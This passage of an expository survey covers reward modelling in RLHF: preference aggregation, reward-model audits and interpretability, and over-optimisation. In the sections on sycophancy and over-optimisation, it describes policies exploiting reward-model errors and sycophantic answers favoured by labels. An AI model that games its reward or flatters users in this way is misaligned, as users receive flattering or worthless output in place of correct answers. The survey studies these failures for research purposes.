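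Labels partly reflect how strongly people feel if those with mild preferences choose less consistently. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. The 60% in the example would then choose A only 73% of the time, and the others would almost never choose it. A would win 44% of the comparisons, so B would rank first. But the fitted difference would be only 0.25, far below the average difference of 3.4. Making the minority's preference ten times stronger would hardly change the fitted difference, because they already choose B almost every time.

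*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the labeller is and which instructions they followed. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

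With hidden context, a reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a network that can give each answer any score.

Adding a third answer, C, to the example shows the effect. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone again chooses their favourite of each pair.

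| Answer | Share of choices won | Average share | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

B now ranks first, even though A beats each of the other answers head to head. The reward model predicts that people choose B over A 58% of the time, but they actually choose A over B 60% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this as a known failure of the Borda count. People's preferences between A and B haven't changed, so the scores partly reflect the developer's decision to include C.

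Labellers can also gain from misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A's average share would be 60%, C's 50% and B's 40%, so A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to comparisons from people who disagree still ranks answers by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. They also prove that, in general, no method can always recover this ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels.

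### Scoring with a distribution

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is a reward model that outputs a distribution of values for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the network gives a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the predicted probability of choosing A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ<sub>N</sub> is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution is a sign that labellers may disagree about the answer, or judge it by different standards.

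They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They measured how much of the variation in value the text itself explains. The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure therefore revealed the mixture, even though the model was given no information about it.

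They also collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of the pairs. A distributional model did so in 32% when they scored each answer by the mean of its distribution, but in 13% when they used the bottom 1%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. They did not train a policy on these scores.

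This method can find disputed answers, but not how strongly people feel. For a single pair, multiplying the gap and both standard deviations by ten leaves the prediction unchanged, so the model can learn about spread only from the way many different comparisons fit together. Taking a low percentile is also a value judgement, because it favours answers that few people would find very bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats rewards as distributions, with the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

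### Majorities that form a cycle

With three labellers, the majority's preferences may not form a ranking. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

To predict a two-thirds majority, the Bradley-Terry model needs a score difference of log 2, or 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores they add up to zero:

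$$\big(r_A-r_B\big)+\big(r_B-r_C\big)+\big(r_C-r_A\big)=0$$

The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which looks like indifference even though each labeller has a definite ranking. DPO has the same problem because its implicit reward also gives each answer a single number.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can match the direction of every majority only if there are no such cycles. They assume that each labeller's ranking is drawn at random and that every possible ranking has some chance of being drawn. With at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle then approaches 1 very quickly as the number of answers grows. The theorem does not show how badly a score would fit, because one cycle among thousands of answers may matter little.

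Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured the misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left about 15,000 votes on 32 models. The cyclic part, which no score can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds of winning. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and the difference was statistically significant. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, so a single score for each model described these votes well. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the evidence for cycles. The votes also covered many prompts, and cycles might be more or less common among answers to one prompt.

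A more detailed reward model does not remove cycles. Dong and colleagues show that a network too coarse to distinguish A from C must give them the same score, while one that can distinguish them is affected by the whole cycle. They split the error into a part due to lost detail, which shrinks as the representation gets richer, and a part due to inconsistent preferences, which tends to grow. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate size. This probably also reflects the limits of training. With perfect fitting, extra detail could not increase the total error, because the scoring function could leave it unused.

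Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores. A network takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer, and two policies compete to produce the preferred answer. In the three-labeller cycle, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the method produces a mixture only when no answer beats all the others. If we ignore the KL penalty, it would always give A in the 60/40 example. The method can represent cycles, but it does not account for how strongly the minority prefers its answer.

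### What people choose and what they value

Labels can be misleading even when everyone has the same values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that labellers work under time pressure and particular instructions, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Xing represents such effects by splitting the log-odds of a choice into three quantities:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\eta+a\,\Delta$$

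Here Δ is the difference in value the labeller would find after careful thought, *a* is the attention they give the comparison, and η is a default that favours one answer for some other reason, such as its format. Fatigue or lack of knowledge would lower *a*. Persuasive wording could raise η for a bad answer.

If A wins 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4. Each of these explanations fits exactly:

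| Difference in value, Δ | Attention, *a* | Default, η | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | A is slightly better |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | A is much better, but the difference is hard to notice |
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 | B is better, but A looks more appealing |

Xing proves that, even across a whole dataset, any assignment of values to the answers can explain any set of choice probabilities, given suitable defaults. More labels of the same kind or a larger network therefore do not help identify the values. To infer values, a researcher has to assume something about attention and defaults that the labels cannot test.

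Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when people agree. Suppose everyone would value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0 after careful thought. B's advantage over C is obvious, so B wins 88% of their comparisons. A's advantages take more effort to notice, so A wins only 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The better answer wins most comparisons in every pair, but the fitted reward ranks B above A. These percentages are close to those in the earlier three-answer example, in which 40% of people ranked A last. A reward model fitted to them could therefore reflect either people who disagree or people who agree but judged in a hurry.

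Information from outside the labels, such as response times, could help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made about 32,000 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, and a slow response to an essay may only mean that it was long. *ResponseRank* adds a signal by ranking comparisons by strength of preference, though its scores still can't be compared across unconnected subjects.

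### Plural and personalised reward models

Another way to handle disagreement is to record who gave each label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys several methods that use this information. The simplest gives each labeller a reliability parameter that multiplies a shared reward. This suits labellers who differ in care or expertise, but not those who differ in values. In the 60/40 example, it would treat the minority as unreliable at recognising that A is better, even though their labels reliably report their own preferences.

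Personalised reward models let the reward itself vary. In one model that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, from work by Lee and colleagues (2026), the probability of a choice is

$$P(A\succ B\mid v,x)=\sigma\Big(v^{\top}\Theta\,\big[\phi(x,A)-\phi(x,B)\big]\Big)$$

The vector *v* describes the labeller, φ describes the prompt and answer, and the matrix Θ determines how much each feature of an answer matters to each kind of person. Few people label enough pairs to train their own reward model, so the method restricts Θ to a small number of patterns that labellers share. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation in data, to diverse preferences.

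If *v* distinguishes the two groups in the 60/40 example, a personalised model can recover the split. It can also recover the strengths of 1 and 10, but only if the noise in each person's choices follows the Bradley-Terry model. Even then, a large difference could mean that someone cares a lot or only that they choose consistently. If *v* omits the characteristic that divides people, such as income in the Pell Grant example, the hidden context remains.

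A developer who trains a single policy for everyone still has to combine the personalised scores. Liu, Shi and Sun consider the choice of target the central statistical problem. Their candidates are average utility, the utility of a subgroup, personalised utility and a robust aggregate. In the 60/40 example, majority rule favours A, average value favours B, and a personalised policy would give each group the answer it prefers. The developer has to choose among these aims, because more preference labels would not show which one is right.

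## What has inspecting reward models revealed?

A reward model that fitted its labels perfectly would still have the limits described so far. Trained networks have further limits because their scores also depend on the language model they started from and on how they generalise to text that no labeller compared. A strange score found in an audit may therefore be unrelated to the labellers' judgements.

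### Scoring every one-word answer

The simplest way to audit a reward model is to score many answers to one prompt and rank them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. Because all the answers share a prompt, the arbitrary constant for each prompt does not affect the ranking.

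In the smallest model, the top answers included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder". Slurs and words for violence filled most of the bottom of the list, but "blacks" and "pathologist" were there too, both with a score of −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31.

The team compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items, from "Sliced bread" to "Freedom of the press". The reward models scored the same items as answers to a prompt reworded to ask for the greatest single thing, person or concept.

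The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average between the reward models and the website's users was 0.29, so they agreed on about 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreements were very large:

| Item | Rank among users | Average rank among reward models |
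|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some disagreement between the reward models and the website's users is expected, because the users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and "Which do you rank higher?" invites a personal answer. The users also did not label the reward models' training data, so the comparison cannot show how far a model departed from its own labellers.

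The disagreement among the reward models is harder to excuse because developers had trained them for much the same purpose. Their average τ with one another was 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as the true reward in their experiments on variance, ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. Developers who treat highly ranked reward models as interchangeable may therefore be training towards different goals.

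Christian and colleagues suspect that the low scores for some groups are a side effect of harmlessness training. Words for these groups are appropriate in some contexts and offensive in others, and a network trained to avoid harmful answers may learn to mark down the words themselves. One of their results fits this explanation. When they searched for the lowest-scoring multi-token answers, "Jews" appeared in the results both for the question about the greatest thing and for one about the worst thing. If the model had learned that the group was bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. The labellers may have objected only to abuse, and the network may have generalised this into a penalty on the word. The researchers did not vary the training data to test this.

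Most of the models also scored common English words higher than rare ones, whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this, but when the team controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, five for "greatest" and two for "best". This bias probably did not come from the labels. The team suggests that the original language model's bias towards frequent words carries over into the rewards.

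The scores also varied more among good answers than among bad ones. Sentiment affected scores more among positive words for the "greatest" question, and usually more among negative words for the "worst" question. People show a similar effect when a question asks them to choose an option rather than to reject one. Labellers usually pick the better answer rather than the worse one, which Christian and colleagues suggest could leave reward models less able to distinguish degrees of harm. In the website comparison, agreement with users was indeed weaker among the 100 items people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19).

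A researcher can try every one-word answer, but these are unlike most of the answers that labellers compare, so their scores depend heavily on generalisation. For longer answers, the team used an algorithm that swaps one token at a time to raise or lower the score. Many of the high-scoring answers it found were ungrammatical, and emojis were common in them. A policy with a KL penalty would rarely write such text, so an unrestricted search can expose faults that matter little in training.

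### Values inherited from pretraining

Two reward models in the audit came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this difference was part of a pattern.

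The same ten reward models ranked 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The models ranked the words in response to 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The Gemma-based models' top ten answers included on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

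Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, language models from which developers built the reward models, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. The difference was present in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model.

To find out whether this was a major difference between the two families or one that the word list happened to pick out, the team turned to the formula for DPO's implicit reward, which works for any two language models. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that two models give to a word, log(*q*/*p*) is the reward that would turn the first model into the second, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The raw ratio is misleading for words that neither model would ever use. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9,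 while a word that goes from 10% to 40% has only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The common word now scores 0.35, and the junk token scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

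With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a piece of text formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally widened with size, so a larger base model probably would not remove the difference.

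The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and using identical data and settings for both. The team trained one pair on the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preferences, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the Gemma-based model learned to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model learned to score communion words such as "families" higher. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, but it did not close and stayed roughly constant for the remaining two-thirds of training.

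More data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and the choice of dataset mattered little. About 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to offset the difference, slightly more than the 93,000 human-labelled pairs in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models also differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

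Some of a reward model's values therefore do not come from its raters. The two models in each experiment learned from the same choices, so those choices cannot explain why one scored "freedom" higher. The experiments do not show which model was closer to the raters' values, or whether either was close. The researchers expect policies to inherit the differences, but they did not train a policy on the reward models' scores.

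If policies inherit the tendencies that reward models get from pretraining, then pretraining affects RLHF through both the KL penalty and the reward model. The penalty keeps the policy close to a pretrained model's behavior, and the reward model brings some pretrained tendencies into the training target. Weakening the penalty would reduce only the first influence. Pretraining also affects DPO, because its policy starts from a pretrained model.

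### Did the labels already contain the bias?

When a bias is present in both the labels and the reward model's scores, an audit needs to compare people's choices with the model's predicted probabilities as well as its rankings, because rankings alone can mislead. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two answers 55% of the time, and length is the only thing a reward model can detect. The best-fitting score difference, log(0.55/0.45) or about 0.2, reproduces the 55% exactly. But the longer answer scores higher in every pair, so someone who counted only which answer scored higher would conclude that the reward model was far more biased than the labellers, although it had added no bias of its own.

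Sycophancy comes partly from the labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe the answers in a set of human comparisons, then tested which qualities predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the most predictive. They also found that both people and a preference model (another name for a reward model) sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A more accurate reward model would reproduce this tendency, so the labels themselves have to improve, for example by using labellers who can check the facts.

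The evidence on length is mixed. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the long-windedness of fine-tuned language models to their reward models. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, which uses HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave text-based reward models four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Ranking performance rose from a ROC-AUC below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where guessing scores 0.5. Each feature had only a weak effect alone, and the combinations mattered more. A simple correlation between length and reward could therefore miss a preference for long answers that applies only to, for example, harmless requests.

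Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. Reward models tended to choose the exaggerated versions, and did so much more often than people did. Overall, the features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices but a positive one with a strong reward model's choices. The counting effect in the 55% example cannot explain the positive correlation, because it only magnifies a tendency that people already have. The researchers link the bias to patterns in the training data, where a feature such as formatting can be more common in chosen answers without being the reason people chose them.

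Audits of social bias have mostly shown that reward models are biased, with less evidence about where the bias comes from. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored text in African American Language below matching text in mainstream English. The models' agreement with human preferences was also about 4 points lower on the dialect texts. That drop suggests that the models are at least partly responsible, since copying the raters' dislike of a dialect should not make a model worse at predicting their preferences. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to the start of a query could reveal racial and gender biases. These biases appeared across different datasets and model architectures, so a developer could not avoid them simply by choosing another base model.

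Political bias shows why an audit needs to vary the training data. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. They then trained reward models on datasets about factual truth, and these leaned left too. So a political lean can appear without any labeller expressing a political preference. Christian and colleagues note that the study did not identify the source of the lean, and their own results make pretraining a plausible source. Repeating the truthfulness experiment with several base models would show how much of the lean comes from pretraining.

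### What saliency maps can find

In a behavioural audit, researchers change a reward model's input and see how the score changes. They can also look inside the network for the features that produced a score. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this for small game environments. They trained their networks on the true reward instead of human labels, so labellers could not have caused the errors they found.

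One environment was a grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network received images of the grid before and after each move. A saliency map shows how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The map for this network showed that it relied almost entirely on the second image, even though the agent covered the goal when it got there, leaving the goal's position visible only in the first. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to return 0 if a goal was visible in the second image and 1 if not.

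They confirmed the guess, which the map alone could not do, by testing the network on transitions that could not occur in the game. When they removed the goal, the network returned a value close to 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they added a second goal, it returned about 0 even though the agent was standing on the first.

In a new environment with two goals, policies trained on the faulty reward still did about as well as policies trained on the true one. Reaching a goal gave a reward of about 0 and everything else gave slightly less, so going to a goal was still best. As with potential-based shaping, a large change in the rewards can leave the best policy unchanged. But if some object in the grid removed all the goals, an agent trained on the same reward would go to that object.

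In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied on the score display, which changes whenever the player earns a point. Removing the display made the model's reward much noisier. Policies trained on this noisier reward still earned 540 points in the altered game, compared with 934 for policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can identify what a reward depends on, but do not predict how a policy will behave. The same limitation applies to audits of language reward models, few of which include training a policy.

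### Reward models designed to be readable

Language reward models have far more inputs than a small grid, so several teams have tried to build explanations into the model itself. The designs break a score into parts that people can name:

- A sparse autoencoder represents the text by a small number of active features from a very large set, and adds up their weights.
- A concept bottleneck first rates the answer on chosen qualities, such as correctness, and computes the reward from those ratings.
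- A mixture of experts contains several scorers and a router, which decides how much each one counts for a given prompt.

In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the method is called SARM. The team trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 models, using about a billion tokens of web text. For a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, this gives 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. They then removed the upper half of the language model and computed the reward as

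$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. The sum makes it possible to say exactly how much each feature contributed. To find out what the features mean, the team collected passages that activated each one and had GPT-4o describe them. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, for example, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight.

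Although the arithmetic is exact, the feature descriptions may be imprecise. GPT-4o described one negative feature as derogatory and offensive, but the passages that activated it included a mild joke about beer and sausages and some advice on living frugally. It described another feature as ethical considerations, but that feature was active on a closing sentence that offered to answer more questions. Someone reading only the descriptions could conclude that the reward model rewarded ethics when it was partly rewarding a polite ending.

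The team also tested whether changing a feature had the expected effect by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while scores for all other answers hardly moved. This is evidence that the feature responds selectively to safe answers. However, the test involved only one feature, and with this method, changing a feature's weight cannot affect answers on which the feature is inactive.

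Making the reward model readable did not reduce its accuracy on the main benchmark. The best version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. Replacing the autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features carry useful information, whether or not their descriptions are right.

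Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, avoid the naming problem by choosing the names in advance. Their model rates each answer on ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety, and a second network weights the concepts according to the prompt. Suppose that for a maths question correctness has a weight of 0.8 and readability 0.2. An answer that beats another by 1 on correctness but loses by 2 on readability then scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 higher, and a reader can see how much each concept contributed to the difference.

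Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the team selected the concept labels that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. Its concept ratings improved faster than with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy in predicting overall preferences was about the same. A judge based on GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the overall preferences in UltraFeedback are not human judgements either. Inspecting this model therefore reveals more about AI judges than about people, although the same design could use human labels.

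Laguna and colleagues also criticise ArmoRM, which combines concept ratings with a mixture of experts. Some of its concepts overlap, the labels for different concepts come from different datasets, and its developers started from a language model already trained on the same preference data. When Laguna and colleagues tried encoders that had probably seen UltraFeedback, the ratings for different concepts were strongly correlated and labelling the concepts no longer helped. In that case, the ratings may not measure separate concepts.

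### Are the explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the score, rather than something merely plausible. The usual way to explain a mixture of experts is to look at the prompts the router sends to each expert. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, point out that this shows where an expert is used but not what it rewards. They instead rank answer pairs by an expert's contribution, which is its routing weight times the difference between its scores for the two answers. An expert with a weight of 0.7 and a score difference of 0.1 contributes 0.07. One with a weight of 0.3 and a difference of 2 contributes 0.6, so it influences the decision much more despite its lower weight.

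They compared this method, called CoCo, with routing-based explanations and with SARM on two preference datasets. For each feature or expert, a language model wrote a description based on the pairs that ranked highest for it. The tests measured how well the description predicted its response to new pairs, how often it favoured the same answer as the whole model on its top-ranked pairs, and how often removing it changed the model's choice on those pairs.

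| Dataset and method | Accuracy of the reward model | Fit of the description (correlation) | Agreement with the whole model | Choices changed by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700K: SARM | 75.7% | 0.06 | 64.4% | 0.7% |
| 700K: experts, by routing | 84.4% | 0.26 | 87.9% | 0.6% |
| 700K: experts, by contribution | 83.6% | 0.36 | 97.4% | 1.3% |
| Reddit: SARM | 62.7% | 0.16 | 68.3% | 1.4% |
| Reddit: experts, by routing | 70.4% | 0.34 | 61.6% | 2.2% |
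| Reddit: experts, by contribution | 68.6% | 0.42 | 92.9% | 7.2% |

CoCo did best on all three tests of the explanations, but its scores were low in absolute terms. Its descriptions had a correlation of at most 0.42 with the experts' behaviour on new pairs. For SARM on the 700K dataset, the correlation was close to zero, which supports the doubts about its feature descriptions. Removing a feature or expert rarely changed the outcome, even on pairs chosen to show its influence. With 20 experts, or thousands of features, several may support the same answer, so describing them one at a time can miss how they combine.

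The high agreement figures are also partly a result of the method, because the total tends to follow an expert on pairs where that expert makes a large contribution. Removing an expert is a fairer test because it intervenes in the model. When Wang and colleagues applied the different ways of ranking pairs to the same model, removing an expert changed 7.9% of choices on the pairs selected by contribution and 8.3% on those selected by routing. How they trained the experts may therefore matter more than how they chose the examples. Five human annotators rated CoCo's examples as the most coherent, but coherent examples can still give an incomplete account of an expert. The team accepts that no test of this kind can establish completeness, since nobody knows the true structure of the preferences.

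Probing is an alternative that works on reward models not designed to be interpretable. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal representation to predict a quality of the answer, such as harmfulness or verbosity. They ran the same test on ordinary language models. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B averaged 76.1% over six qualities, while Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 71.8%. Most of the information was therefore available without training on preferences, which agrees with the evidence on inheritance.

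A successful probe shows that the representation contains some information, but not that the score depends on it. A network might represent verbosity accurately and give it no weight. Huo and colleagues also estimate which qualities matter for a particular score by measuring how close the answer's representation is to typical examples of each quality. Using this estimate to decide how much to trust the scores in training raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points. The estimate is therefore useful, but the gain does not prove that the nearest quality determined the score.

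### Reading the preference data directly

A researcher who wants to learn about people could study their choices directly, without a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, WIMHF, in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. It represents each answer as a vector, trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair, and has a language model describe the resulting features. The researcher can then test which features predict the labels. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. The datasets also conflicted. For example, Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while HH-RLHF labellers tended to reject them. Chatbot Arena users often voted against refusals, even when the alternative was toxic.

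A single score would hide such conflicts, as in the earlier 60/40 example. A developer who studies the data can find them and relabel or remove examples before training anything.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) aims for a written summary instead. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices, such as favouring the more concise answer. The method then merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the labels, and keeps the best as a short "constitution". To check the result, the researchers have a language model relabel the pairs using only those principles, then count how often it matches the original choices. People can check the list for principles that the labellers never intended to follow.

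These methods still rely on a language model to write the descriptions, and it may be biased towards explanations that sound reasonable. A principle may also predict people's choices without being the reason for them. If longer answers tend to be more complete, the labels alone may not show whether people wanted length or completeness. A reward model has the same problem, but a researcher can at least test it by giving it a long, empty answer and checking the score.

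Direct inspection also leaves out part of what a reward model has learned. When Wang and colleagues ran WIMHF on their two datasets, its features predicted 60.4% of the choices in one and 65.5% in the other, while their readable mixture of experts reached 83.6% and 68.6%. The mixture had an advantage because it started from a network already trained as a reward model. Still, the large gap on the first dataset suggests that people's choices followed patterns that a short list of features does not capture.

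The main reason to inspect a reward model as well as its preference data is that the policy trains on the model's scores, not on the data. The reward models that favoured "freedom" and those that favoured "love" had learned from identical preferences, so studying those preferences could not have revealed the difference. A developer who inspects both the labels and the scores can tell which biases to correct by collecting better labels and which by changing the base model or the training method.

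This kind of audit is also possible with DPO. The weighted log-ratio that Christian and colleagues used on Llama and Gemma could compare a DPO policy with its reference word by word. Researchers can also study the policy's internal features. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained probes to recover the feedback signal from the activations of policies, including some trained with DPO. This required building sets of matched positive, neutral and negative texts and training autoencoders on several layers. With an explicit reward model, a developer can read the score directly, before training any policy on it.

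## What happens to a reward model's errors when a policy is optimised against it?

Developers usually test a reward model on answers like those in its training data and report an average error. Optimising a policy against the reward model makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them. A type of overrated answer that was rare in the test can therefore become the policy's usual output.

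Best-of-n sampling gives the simplest example. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right, and their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining answer is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the model gives it a 2. The average error is only 0.002, and the model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The outcome depends on n:

| Samples, n | Chance of drawing an overrated answer | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true reward |
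|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.99 | 0.01 |

The true reward peaks at about 30 samples and then falls almost to zero, while the reward model's score keeps rising, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens without the reward model getting any worse.

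### Measuring the decline with a gold model

To plot this curve for a real system, researchers would have to pay people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

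The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas described it well, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient *a* describes the early gains, and *b* describes how quickly errors reduce them. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples.

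With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Samples, n | Distance, d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
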